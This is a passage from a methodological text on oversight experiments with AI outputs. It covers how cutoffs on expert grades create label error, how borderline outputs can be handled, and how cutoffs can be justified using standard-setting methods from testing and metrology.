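If the difference has the same direction at every cutoff in the sweep, the experimenter can report that direction with more confidence, and can give the range of sizes instead of only the size at the planned cutoff. But agreement at five cutoffs doesn't count as five separate confirmations. In the running example, the chance errors in the difference at cutoffs of 6 and 7 have a correlation of 0.67, so a sample that overstates the difference at one cutoff will tend to overstate it at the other.

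A change in direction indicates a real trade-off when the curve is clearly positive at one end and clearly negative at the other, by more than chance would produce. No single pass rate or accuracy can then summarise the comparison. If the curve only moves slightly above and below zero, the experiment found no clear difference.

Averaging the results over every cutoff gives a number that the experimenter could already calculate from the original scores. For grades in whole points from 0 to 10, the average difference in pass rate over the ten cutoffs is one tenth of the difference in average grade. If an overseer scores on the same scale, its average error rate is one tenth of the average distance between its scores and the reference grades, because a score that is three points off gives the wrong verdict at exactly three cutoffs.

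## Outputs close to the cutoff

Any cutoff will mislabel some outputs, because expert grades contain errors. If the cutoff is 6, an unusually strict expert may fail an output that deserves a 6.2 by giving it a 5.8. The same error would not change the label of an output that deserves a 9. Experimenters therefore have to decide what to do with borderline outputs, whose grades are so close to the cutoff that a grading error could change their labels.

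### How grading error becomes label error

Let an output's true quality be the average grade it would get from a very large number of equally qualified experts. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the random error in one grade. An output gets the wrong label when the error pushes its grade across the cutoff. If the errors follow a bell curve and the output's true quality is *d* points from the cutoff, the probability of this is

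Φ(−*d*/SEM)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Distance from the cutoff | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 SEM | 31% |
| 1 SEM | 16% |
| 1.5 SEM | 7% |
| 2 SEM | 2% |

Suppose the reference grades in the running example have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that real differences in quality account for 80% of their variance and error for the other 20%. The SEM is 2 × √0.2, or about 0.9 points. With a cutoff of 6, an output whose true quality is 6.5 has a 29% chance of getting a fail label.

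Averaging the grades of *k* experts divides the SEM by √*k* if their errors are independent. The chance of mislabeling this output then falls to 13% with four experts and about 1% with sixteen.

The experimenter knows an output's grade but not its true quality. Measurement scientists have the same problem when they test whether a product meets a specification. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the probability that an item meets a minimum requirement *T* as Φ((*y* − *T*)/*u*), where *y* is the measured value and *u* its standard uncertainty. In one of its examples, a container must withstand at least 490 kPa. A test gives a bursting strength of 509.7 kPa with an uncertainty of 8.6 kPa, so the container has a 99% chance of having met the requirement. If the measured value had been exactly 490 kPa, the chance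 would have been 50%.

That calculation assumes that little is known about the item before the measurement. An experimenter with 200 graded outputs knows more, which matters when few outputs pass. In the running example, most outputs are close to 6, so an output graded exactly 8 is more likely to have a true quality of 7.6 than 8.4. The best estimate of its true quality is 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6, with a typical error of 0.8. With a cutoff of 8, the output is labeled a pass, but there is only a 31% chance that its true quality is at least 8.

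### The highest accuracy an overseer can reach

Wrong labels limit verdict accuracy even for a perfect overseer. If an overseer knew every output's true quality, its scores would have a correlation with the reference grades equal to the square root of their reliability. Putting this into the arcsine formula for a cutoff at the median gives

highest accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π

| Reliability of the reference grades | Overseer who knows the true quality | Second panel of equally good experts |
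|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | 81.5% | 74.7% |
| 0.8 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| 0.9 | 89.8% | 85.6% |
| 0.95 | 92.8% | 89.9% |

With a reliability of 0.8, about 30 of the 200 labels in the running example are wrong, so an overseer with 80% accuracy is only about five points below the maximum of about 85%.

The last column shows how often a second panel's labels would match the first panel's. This rate is lower because both panels make errors. Education researchers call it classification consistency, which *Classification Consistency Under the Compound Multinomial Model* (Lee, 2005) defines as the agreement between classifications based on two parallel forms of a test. Classification accuracy is their term for agreement with the category that a person's true score would give. Test developers rarely have two sets of scores for the same people, so *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy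 of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) presents a method for estimating both figures from one set of scores and its reliability. An oversight experimenter could use this method to report the ceiling alongside the overseer's accuracy.

Noise in the labels also reduces the measured difference in accuracy between protocols. If the labels were based on true quality, the unaided overseer would be right 73.4% of the time and the assisted one 78.6%, a difference of 5.2 points. With the actual labels, their accuracy is 70.5% and 74.7%, a difference of 4.2 points.

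An overseer's accuracy can exceed the ceiling if it makes the same errors as the experts. For example, if the experts and the overseer both give longer answers too much credit, the overseer's verdicts will match some of the wrong labels. An accuracy above the ceiling is therefore a reason to look for a shared bias, unless the excess is small enough to be due to chance.

### Keeping the borderline outputs

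The simplest choice is to keep every output and accept that some labels are wrong. Random errors affect both protocols in the same way, so they shrink the difference between the protocols but don't reverse it. Errors that mostly go in one direction are a more serious problem.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found an example in short factual questions. Two AI models answered the questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers used the Brier score to test whether other estimates, such as adjusted versions of the originals, were better. The score is the average squared gap between an estimate and a label of 1 for right or 0 for wrong.

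The researchers used both human labels and an automatic check to grade 141 answers. The check, which looked for an exact match with a list of accepted answers, rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers but never accepted a wrong one. The estimates that the researchers had selected using exact matches were 0.239 better than the models' original estimates by the automatic labels, but 0.103 worse by the human labels. In a repeat on new questions, the selected estimates were again better by the automatic labels and worse by the human labels, but the disadvantage by human labels was only 0.017 and could have been due to chance.

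Wrong labels shift the difference in Brier score between two methods, *a* and *b*, by

−2 × the average of (*p*ₐ − *p*_b)(*s* − *Y*)

where *p*ₐ and *p*_b are the methods' estimates for an answer, *s* is the label it received and *Y* is the correct label. An answer adds nothing to the shift if its label is right or if the two methods give it the same estimate. A pass–fail verdict is an estimate of 1 or 0, so the formula also applies to verdict accuracy. A wrong label can only affect the comparison of two protocols on outputs where their verdicts differ.

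Suppose experts tend to undervalue unconventional solutions, and an AI assistant helps the overseer see that these solutions work. The assistant's best contributions would then count as false passes. Keeping the borderline outputs is safe when the experts' errors are unrelated to the differences between the protocols, but an experimenter can only check this by examining some of the outputs on which the verdicts differ.

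### Dropping them

An experimenter might instead exclude outputs near the cutoff because their labels are unreliable. In the running example, excluding every output graded within a point of 6 removes about 77 of the 200. The table shows how this affects verdict accuracy.

| | All 200 outputs | The 123 outputs left | The 77 dropped outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseer | 70.5% | 78.7% | 57.2% |
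| Overseer with the assistant | 74.7% | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| Overseer who knows the true quality | 85.2% | 95.9% | 68.1% |

Dropping the borderline outputs reduces the share of wrong labels from 15% to 4%, but the remaining outputs are also easier to judge. The unaided overseer's accuracy rises to 78.7%, whereas perfect labels for all 200 outputs would raise it only to 73.4%. Most of the increase therefore comes from leaving out the hard cases.

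Results are hard to compare between experiments that treat borderline outputs differently. An unaided overseer in an experiment that drops these outputs would appear more accurate than an assisted overseer in one that keeps them. Dropping a wider band of scores around the cutoff would raise measured accuracy further, so the choice of width can also make a result look better than it is.

Within a single experiment, an experimenter who drops borderline outputs would need about 1,280 expert-graded outputs per protocol to detect the assistant's benefit, including the dropped ones, instead of 1,770. Borderline outputs carry so little information about the overseer that removing them reduces noise more than it reduces the useful sample. The comparison stays fair as long as the experimenter uses the reference grades to decide which outputs to drop, and drops the same ones for every protocol. Reporting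 the accuracy on all outputs and the number dropped also helps.

### Adding a third category

An experimenter can put borderline outputs in a third category instead of calling them acceptable or unacceptable. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from a global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes a similar scheme with four categories: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A laboratory uses the two conditional categories when a measurement is so close to the limit that its uncertainty could change the result.

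In the running example, the experimenter could label outputs graded below 5 as clear fails, those from 5 to just under 7 as borderline, and those graded 7 or above as clear passes. This creates two new cutoffs, each with outputs close to it. An output graded exactly 7 has a 60% chance of a true quality below 7, so it probably belongs in the middle category. But it has only about a 1% chance of a true quality below 5, so serious errors, such as labelling a clear fail as a clear pass, become rare.

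The experimenter still has to decide what counts as a correct verdict on a borderline output. Standards for product testing don't settle this. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* recognises inconclusive results but doesn't give rules for acting on them.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by reporting how often the overseer passes outputs in each category. The unaided overseer passes 79% of the clear passes, 50% of the borderline outputs and 21% of the clear fails. With the assistant, the figures are 84%, 50% and 16%. The assistant helps the overseer pass more of the clear passes and fewer of the clear fails, whereas a protocol that made the overseer more lenient would raise all three figures.

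### Letting graders or overseers abstain

Graders and overseers can also identify difficult outputs by declining to judge them. These abstentions are useful, but they give an overseer an easy way to look more accurate without judging any better. If the unaided overseer abstained on every output it would have scored between 5 and 7, its accuracy on the rest would rise from 70.5% to 78.7%. Accuracy after abstentions is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of outputs the overseer judged.

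Treating every abstention as an error prevents this, but it can be just as misleading. Feng and colleagues examined four AI graders that could abstain from judging an answer. Between 79% and 89% of the answers they abstained on were correct, so counting those answers as wrong would usually have been a mistake.

Those percentages do not measure how much excluding the answers would distort the results. Each grader gave the reply to only 9 to 28 answers, and correct answers were common overall. In the researchers' pilot, for example, 82% of the 141 answers were correct. Removing a small group with a similar share of correct answers would barely change the overall figure.

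Repeatability was a clearer problem. When the researchers ran each grader twice, "cannot judge" was among the replies least likely to recur for the same answer, so a second run would have excluded a partly different set of answers. Models also abstained at different rates. On a later set of 998 answers, three AI judges running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left about 0.5% unscored, while GPT-6.1 Terra, given the same instructions, declined to score 8% to 13%.

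The treatment of abstentions did change one of the study's conclusions, although those abstentions came from the models answering the questions. In the repeat on new questions, 32 replies were refusals to answer, and the selected estimates were significantly worse than the originals only if refusals counted as failures. The disadvantage was 0.017 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.060) with refusals left out and 0.051 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.089) with them counted as failures.

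The researchers responded by building FactForm, a grader designed to score every answer. An AI judge fills in a short form about each answer, and a program converts the form to a score between 0 and 1. If the judge is unsure, the program gives about half credit. Judgments that are easy to confuse get similar scores, so the score changes little if the judge switches from one to the other.

FactForm's error on the new answers was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best of eight other methods. This error averages the mean score of wrong answers and the mean shortfall from full marks of correct ones. FactForm also looked up facts on Wikipedia, which the other methods could not do, so scoring uncertain answers explains only part of its advantage. Its scores also differed more between two AI models than two rival judges' scores did (0.033 on average, against about 0.02), mostly because of a few large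 disagreements. The study covered only short factual answers, so it is unclear whether the method would work for essays or research reports.

### Grading borderline outputs again

When a result is too close to call, testing laboratories can also take another measurement, as OIML notes. Similarly, an oversight experimenter can ask more experts to grade only the outputs near the cutoff, where most of the wrong labels are. In the running example, about 24 of the 30 wrong labels are among the 77 outputs graded within a point of 6.

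| Plan | Expert grades needed | Wrong labels out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per output | 200 | about 30 |
| Two more experts for the borderline outputs | about 354 | about 19 |
| Three experts for every output | 600 | about 18 |

Adding experts only for outputs near the cutoff removes almost as many wrong labels as using three experts for every output, at about 60% of the cost. About five outputs keep their wrong labels because their first grades were more than a point from the cutoff, so nobody checks them again. Errors that all the experts share also remain, as with any panel.

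The disadvantage is that the experimenter can't easily change the cutoff later. Testing other cutoffs would rely on single grades in some places and averages of three in others, so label quality would vary along the scale. The experimenter should also choose the band before seeing the overseer's verdicts. Otherwise, they would be tempted to regrade only the outputs the overseer seemed to get wrong.

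### Moving the cutoff to be safe

When one kind of error is worse than the other, laboratories often use a guard band, a gap between the limit an item has to meet and a stricter limit for its measured value. ILAC lists common widths as multiples of the expanded uncertainty, which is about two standard errors of measurement. Without a guard band, an accepted item can have an almost 50% chance of failing the requirement. A guard band of 0.83 times the expanded uncertainty keeps this chance below 5%, and one equal to the expanded uncertainty keeps it below 2.5%. These figures assume normally distributed errors and a single limit.

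In the running example, a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty would raise the pass mark for the reference grades from 6 to about 7.8. Almost every output that passed would have a true quality of at least 6, but the share of outputs that passed would fall from 50% to 19%. About 63% of the outputs with a true quality of at least 6 would get a fail label. ILAC warns that using a guard band to reduce false acceptances always increases false rejections.

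A guard band is therefore more useful for making decisions than for measuring an overseer's accuracy. Someone who needs outputs that are almost certainly acceptable, perhaps as training examples, may be willing to discard many good ones. In an oversight experiment, however, an output with a true quality of 7 would usually be labeled a fail, so an overseer who correctly passed it would appear to have made a false pass.

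The guard band can go on either side of the limit. To be sure that a driver was speeding, police can require a measured speed somewhat above the limit before they issue a fine. An experimenter who cares more about false fails than false passes could likewise set the pass mark below 6. Because an item can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement.

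### When experts disagree about the standard

The methods above assume that each output has a single true quality and that grades scatter around it, but free-form outputs don't always have one. OIML makes a similar assumption explicit by limiting its guide to properties with an "essentially unique true value".

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners independently graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They scored each answer from 0 to 10, using the same official rules and model answers. They mostly agreed on 12 of the answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Including the other three answers reduced alpha to 0.36.

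Those three answers reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of law it depended on. The official rules allow 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover this omission.

| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
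| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

A pass in the real exam requires roughly half marks, so 5 is a natural cutoff. The averages make all three answers look borderline, although no examiner gave any of them a grade between 2 and 6. All three answers pass by majority vote, but the third fails if the average is used, even though the examiners disagreed about all three for the same reason.

More examiners would not solve this problem. If they also split two to one, the average would settle at about 5.1, and small changes in the mix of examiners would still decide the label. Dropping the answers would hide that the rules are incomplete. An experimenter has to look at the individual grades to tell this kind of disagreement from ordinary grading error.

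Ordinary error affected the grades too. With a cutoff of 5, the examiners also disagreed about whether two of the other 12 answers passed, and with a cutoff of 6, they disagreed about five. One of these answers received grades of 3, 4 and 6, and more graders could help settle such a case. These counts come from only 15 answers, so they are illustrations, not reliable estimates of how often experts disagree.

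If an experimenter had used AI graders to settle the borderline cases, the labels would have reflected the majority view, with no sign that a qualified examiner disagreed. The researchers asked 26 AI models to grade the same answers, and 22 gave the three contested answers an average of at least 5, close to the view of examiners B and C. None consistently shared examiner A's stricter view.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so none of its scores was within a point of the cutoff. Relying on its scores alone would have hidden the borderline cases. A score far from the cutoff is evidence of a secure label only if the grader also uses scores near the cutoff.

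Akarajaradwong and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement between the examiners, so they didn't let them agree on a common standard beforehand. An oversight experimenter usually wants consistent labels, and could ask the experts to grade a few pilot outputs together and discuss large differences. If the experts can agree on a rule for the missing citation, they can regrade the affected answers. If they can't, the experimenter can calculate the overseer's accuracy twice, counting the contested answers first as passes and then as fails.

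## Ways of choosing and justifying a cutoff

The running example has used a cutoff of 6 without a stated reason. An experimenter who reports that an overseer was right 70% of the time should be able to say what the experts' pass label meant. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, that there is no purely objective way to choose a cutoff. Every method relies on someone's judgment of what is good enough, but some methods make that judgment easier to examine.

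### Human performance

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how long a task an AI agent can complete half the time. They measured length by how long skilled people take. Their method requires every attempt to be a success or a failure, but some of their 170 tasks have continuous scores.

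The study used 97 software tasks from a larger collection called HCAST, each with a target score as its cutoff. Human professionals aimed for the same targets, and the researchers counted a human attempt as successful only if it reached the target. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, people had no target and eight hours to score as high as they could, so the cutoff is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

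The HCAST and RE-Bench cutoffs have different meanings. Researchers set the HCAST targets by hand, and the human attempts show only that someone can reach them. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts reached the target. The RE-Bench cutoff is based on the average human score, so about half of the human attempts would fail it if the scores were spread evenly around that average. It may also be too high, because the people whose scores were used could use AI tools.

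When Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of nearly two hours. With the cutoffs, only the newer o3 came close to that, at 110 minutes. The researchers think the original scores capture more information from RE-Bench but overstate the horizons of recent models, because earning half the marks on average is easier than matching a person half the time.

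A cutoff based on human performance also depends on which people are tested. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. On one issue, a maintainer earned full marks in 20 minutes, while a contractor earned a quarter of the marks in 113. A cutoff based on the contractors' performance would be much easier to reach than one based on the maintainers'.

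An oversight experimenter could mix expert-written outputs with the AI's, have graders score them all without knowing who wrote which, and use the average score of the expert outputs as the cutoff. Estimating that average precisely takes many expert outputs. If 20 expert outputs averaged 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the cutoff would run from about 5.9 to 7.7. In the running example, about half of the AI outputs would pass with a cutoff of 5.9, and about a fifth with a cutoff of 7.7.

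### A description in words

METR's maintainers graded the solutions to those issues as they would review a colleague's code. A solution got 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small blemishes, and 1 if they could merge it as it was. A reader can tell what a pass means whether an experimenter sets the cutoff at 0.75, for "good enough to use", or at 1, for "usable without changes".

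The average score is harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 over five attempts at one issue. Three solutions scoring 0.75 each and two scoring 0 would give that average, but so would two perfect solutions, one scoring 0.25 and two scoring 0. The maintainers could use three of the solutions in the first case and two in the second.

A cutoff defined in words works only if the words cover the outputs that graders see. The examiners of the mock Thai bar exam disagreed most about answers with an omission that their rules did not mention. Longer scales make this problem worse. If a 0–10 scale has descriptions only for 0, 5 and 10, graders have to guess where "usable" begins. Zieky and Perie recommend at most three or four levels, because people struggle to distinguish more, and say that the descriptions must be written before anyone chooses a cutoff.

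Whether a report is usable also depends on the user. A specialist could safely use a summary with one wrong date, but a newcomer might repeat the mistake. The phrase "without changes" may be stricter than the experimenter intends, since a single typo would make an excellent report fail.

### The Angoff method

Educational testers have more formal procedures. *Making the Cut* (Rotherham, 2006) explains how American states use one that William Angoff developed in 1971. A panel of judges first discusses what a barely competent student can do. Each judge estimates the share of such students who would answer each question correctly, and the average of these estimates becomes the cutoff. The judges then see each other's results, discuss them and repeat the process if necessary.

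For AI outputs, the judges would imagine a barely acceptable output instead of a student. Suppose three experts set a cutoff for AI summaries of research papers, using a rubric with five criteria worth two points each. The experts estimate what percentage of the points a barely acceptable summary would earn.

| Criterion | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the main finding correctly | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
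| Reports figures accurately | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Describes the method | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Mentions the main limitations | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Is clearly written | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| **Cutoff out of 10** | 6.6 | 7.4 | 5.8 | **6.6** |

If the summaries had the same grades as the outputs in the running example, 24% would pass at Expert B's cutoff and 54% at Expert C's. Their largest disagreement is about limitations, so they should discuss that first. Three experts are too few in practice, and Zieky and Perie cite research that suggests using 10 to 15.

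The estimates are the weak point. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* points out that judges may have very different borderline candidates in mind, and *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate how likely such a candidate is to answer each question correctly. Estimating is probably even harder with AI outputs. Teachers have met many barely competent students, but few experts have read enough AI summaries to know what a barely acceptable one looks like, and it might have flawless prose but include an invented figure.

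A cutoff on the total also lets strengths make up for serious faults. A summary that got the main finding wrong but was otherwise perfect would score 8 and pass. The experimenter can prevent this by also requiring a minimum score for the main finding. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose in *Standard setting anchor statements* asking judges how important it is to know the material, instead of how difficult the question is for a borderline candidate.

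### The contrasting-groups method

Angoff's method needs a rubric with separate criteria, but the contrasting-groups method also works when experts give each output a single overall grade. Researchers first choose a group of good outputs and a group of poor ones, using evidence other than the grades. They then set the cutoff where it best separates the two groups.

In a pilot for an oversight experiment, one panel could say whether it would accept each of 80 outputs. A second panel would grade the same outputs from 0 to 10 without seeing the first panel's answers.

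| Grade | Outputs the first panel accepted | Outputs the first panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or below | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 or above | 18 | 3 |

Accepted outputs outnumber rejected ones at every grade from 6 upwards, so the cutoff is 6. It fails 5 accepted outputs and passes 11 rejected ones, for a total of 16 errors. A cutoff of 5 would produce 20 errors, and a cutoff of 7 would produce 18. If each false pass counted as two errors, 7 would be the best cutoff.

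The result also depends on the mix of outputs in the pilot. If there were twice as many rejected outputs with the same spread of grades, accepted outputs would outnumber rejected ones only at grades of 7 and above. Comparing the percentage of each group that received each grade, instead of the counts, avoids this.

The cutoff from the contrasting-groups method can depend on how the groups are defined. In *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues (2025) sought a pass mark for a 50-point scale that rates how well doctors perform a lung treatment on a simulated newborn. Five judges using Angoff's method arrived at 35. The contrasting-groups method gave 33 when "experienced" meant having done the procedure more than five times, which only six of the 40 participants had. It gave 31 when the researchers counted anyone who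 had done more than ten intubations, a related skill, as experienced.

These small differences would change how many participants pass. The 40 scores averaged 31.7 with a standard deviation of 6.0. On a bell curve with those values, about 29% of participants would pass at 35, 41% at 33 and 55% at 31. Rostoker and colleagues chose between the methods by considering the harm of passing someone who isn't ready, and recommended 35 partly because a higher mark should make patients safer.

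### Costs and benefits

Sometimes an experimenter can estimate those costs. Let *p* be the probability that an output is acceptable, as judged by the overseer. Let *B* be the net benefit of accepting a good output and *C* the net cost of accepting a bad one, both compared with rejecting it. Accepting the output is worthwhile on average if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* is above zero, which means

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

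Suppose a software team can accept an AI's code or write its own. Good code saves two hours, and bad code takes six hours to find and undo. The team should accept code only if it is more than 6/(2 + 6) = 75% likely to be good. Accepting saves an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 hours at 80% and loses an average of 0.4 hours at 70%.

This cutoff sets how confident the overseer must be that an output is acceptable, not how good the output must be to count as acceptable. In the running example, the experts' cutoff would stay at 6 and only the overseer's pass mark would change. An output that the unaided overseer scores at about 7.8 has a 75% chance of a reference grade of at least 6. With the assistant, a score of about 7.4 is enough for the same chance, because the scores are more reliable. The overseer would therefore accept about 25% of the outputs with the assistant and 18% without it.

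Practical consequences, such as time saved, can also justify a cutoff on quality, but that takes a separate calculation. If writing a report from scratch takes 4 hours and repairing an AI draft takes 10 hours minus one hour for each point of its grade, repairing the draft saves time only if its grade is above 6. An experimenter could then define an acceptable draft as one worth repairing.

The cost rule works only if the overseer's probabilities are accurate. If the overseer considers some code 80% likely to be good but only 60% of it is, accepting that code loses 1.2 hours on average instead of saving 0.4. The rule also treats all bad outputs as equally harmful, although code that deletes customer data is much worse than code that won't run. When the harm varies this much, it is better to estimate the harm at each grade and accept outputs whose expected value is positive. That calculation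 uses the full grades and needs no cutoff on quality.

### Convention

Many experimenters use a cutoff that others have used. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that tests AI models for behaviours such as sycophancy. The tool generates scenarios, runs them on a model and uses a judge model to score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Its main measure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. It can also report the average score, so users don't have to rely on the cutoff.

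A shared cutoff of 7, like the cutoffs of 30 and 50 in emergent misalignment research, makes results easier to compare, but that doesn't show that 7 is a sensible place to divide the scale. To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. Anthropic says in its announcement of the tool that this agreement matters most because the researchers often use score thresholds.

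That is reassuring about transcripts the judge scores as high, but agreement was less consistent in the medium group, where a person might give a 7 to a transcript the judge scored 6. Those transcripts can affect the elicitation rate considerably. When the researchers ran the same scenarios five times, the ones with middling average scores varied most from run to run, so some could easily cross the cutoff by chance.

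A convention can also lose its meaning when an experimenter borrows it from another field. *Personalizing Education through an Adaptive LMS with Integrated LLMs* (2025) passes or fails AI models' writing at 20 out of 36, a benchmark from the ACT, an American college admissions test. Students who reach the benchmark have a 50% chance of getting at least a B in related college courses, but there is no reason to expect it to predict anything about a language model. The benchmark also applies to a combined English score, and writing is only one part of that score.

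*Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests AI models on the practical part of an office-software exam, uses 60 points as a reference threshold for interpreting scores. A model that reaches 60 has not passed the whole exam, because the benchmark covers only the practical part.

### The median

An experimenter who has no other basis for choosing a cutoff can use the median grade, so that half the outputs pass. An overseer who rejects everything will then be right only half the time. If the grades follow a bell curve, the median also discards less information than any other cutoff.

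The disadvantage is that what counts as acceptable depends on the sample. In medical education, this is called a relative standard, because a candidate's result depends on how the others did, whereas an absolute standard is independent of the group. *Standard setting* describes both types. In the running example, where the median is 6, an output graded 6.5 passes. If a better model raised every other grade by a point, the same output would fail. The pass rate would still be about 50%, so it could not show that the new model was better.

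A median split can still be useful for comparing two protocols on the same outputs. It then tests whether the overseer can tell the better half from the worse half. The halves should be labeled "above the median" and "below the median" rather than "pass" and "fail", since all the outputs might be excellent or all might be useless.

Tied grades can also prevent a median cutoff from splitting answers evenly. Of GPT-5.1's 143 answers to *FactoryBench*'s wrong-setting questions, 75 got zero, so the median was zero. All 143 pass if answers at the median count as passes, but only 68 pass if answers must score above it.

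### Moving a cutoff to another scale or judge

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* gives reason to doubt that 3 out of 5 and 6 out of 10 are the same standard. Six AI judges scored the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed only in range. The researchers converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and measured how well each judge agreed with itself. An agreement value of 1 means identical scores.

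Agreement between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales averaged 0.95 for ratings of how toxic a text was, but only 0.73 for ratings of answer quality in open-ended conversations. For one small model, Mistral-7B, agreement on the conversations was 0.43. Agreement between people and the AI judges ranged from 0.805 on the 0–10 scale to 0.853 on the 0–5 scale.

The study did not test cutoffs, but inconsistent scores would affect them. If a judge in the running example scored every output half a point higher than a simple conversion of its 0–5 scores, the pass rate at a cutoff of 6 would rise from 50% to 60%. An experimenter could correct this by having the judge score a pilot sample on both scales, then choosing the new cutoff that passes the same share of outputs. But if the judge also ranks the outputs differently on the new scale, the same number would pass, though some of them would be different outputs.

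Changing the judge can have a larger effect. On the 40 transcripts that Anthropic's researchers scored by hand, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers refined the instructions by looking at the Claude models' mistakes. Even so, a cutoff of 7 would probably pick out quite different transcripts with each judge. Rotherham similarly warns that a cutoff of 33 out of 50 on one school test may be more or less demanding than 27 out of 50 on another.

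### Fixing the cutoff before the results

For most oversight experiments, the most practical way to set a cutoff is probably to describe an acceptable output in words, then run a contrasting-groups pilot to find the grade that matches the description. Readers can learn what a pass means from the description, and the pilot shows how well the grades separate outputs that experts would accept from those they would reject. Both steps are done before the main experiment, so its results can't influence them.

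This timing matters even when nobody searches for a cutoff that gives a significant difference. Rotherham, who sat on the Virginia board that set the state's cutoffs, writes that state policymakers want to look good, which tends to lower pass marks. This influence can be subtle, affecting even the choice of who sits on the panel. An experimenter who hopes that a protocol works has a similar interest in the outcome.

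Panels can use data when they set a cutoff. In the Bookmark method, which more than half of American states have used, judges look at test questions arranged from easiest to hardest and mark where each level of performance begins. In the third and last round, they also see what share of students would fall below each mark. An oversight experimenter could show a panel the pass rates from a pilot, so that the panel would notice if almost every output failed at its cutoff. The panel should not see how accurate the overseer is at each cutoff or which protocol does better.

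Zieky and Perie advise documenting the process as though someone will later have to reconstruct and defend every part of it. For an oversight experiment, that means recording the panel's members and instructions, each judge's ratings, and the reason for any later adjustment. If the cutoff proves unworkable, for example because only three of the 200 outputs pass, the experimenter can choose another, but should report the results at both and say which came first.

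## When pass or fail is the quantity to measure

Some questions are about whether an output is good enough, and an average grade doesn't show that. For other questions, even a well-justified cutoff can be the wrong way to summarise an experiment. The choice depends on how the outputs will be used.

### All-or-nothing uses

Pass or fail is the right thing to measure when an output triggers an all-or-nothing action and differences in quality among outputs on the same side of the cutoff matter little.

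Suppose a builder uses an AI to draft permit applications, and an overseer decides which drafts are worth the filing fee. The planning office grants the same permit to every application that meets its requirements, and refused applicants can't try again. An application graded 9.8 is therefore worth no more to the builder than one graded 7, and one graded 5.9 is worth no more than one graded 2. The builder needs the overseer's verdicts to be right, so the experimenter should measure verdicts.

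A scientist who has an AI summarise research papers, by contrast, reads every summary and learns more from one graded 9 than from one graded 7. She doesn't treat a grade of 6 as a cutoff, so converting the grades to pass or fail would impose a decision that nobody makes.

Many uses fall in between, because the action is all-or-nothing but quality still matters within each category. A developer who filters outputs for training data either keeps or discards each one, but a training set full of 9s may well produce a better model than one full of 6s. A company either releases a model or holds it back, but releasing a dangerous model by mistake is much worse than releasing a slightly disappointing one.

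An experimenter can make this concrete by putting a value on both things. If reaching the cutoff is worth *a* and each point of grade is worth *b*, then

average value of an output = *a* × pass rate + *b* × average grade

For the permit applications *b* is zero, and for the summaries *a* is zero. The steady and erratic models described earlier illustrate the case where neither is zero. With a cutoff of 1, the erratic model's pass rate is 5.3 percentage points higher, but its average grade is 0.1 lower. It is more valuable only if 0.053*a* is greater than 0.1*b*, that is, if reaching the cutoff is worth more than about 1.9 points of grade.

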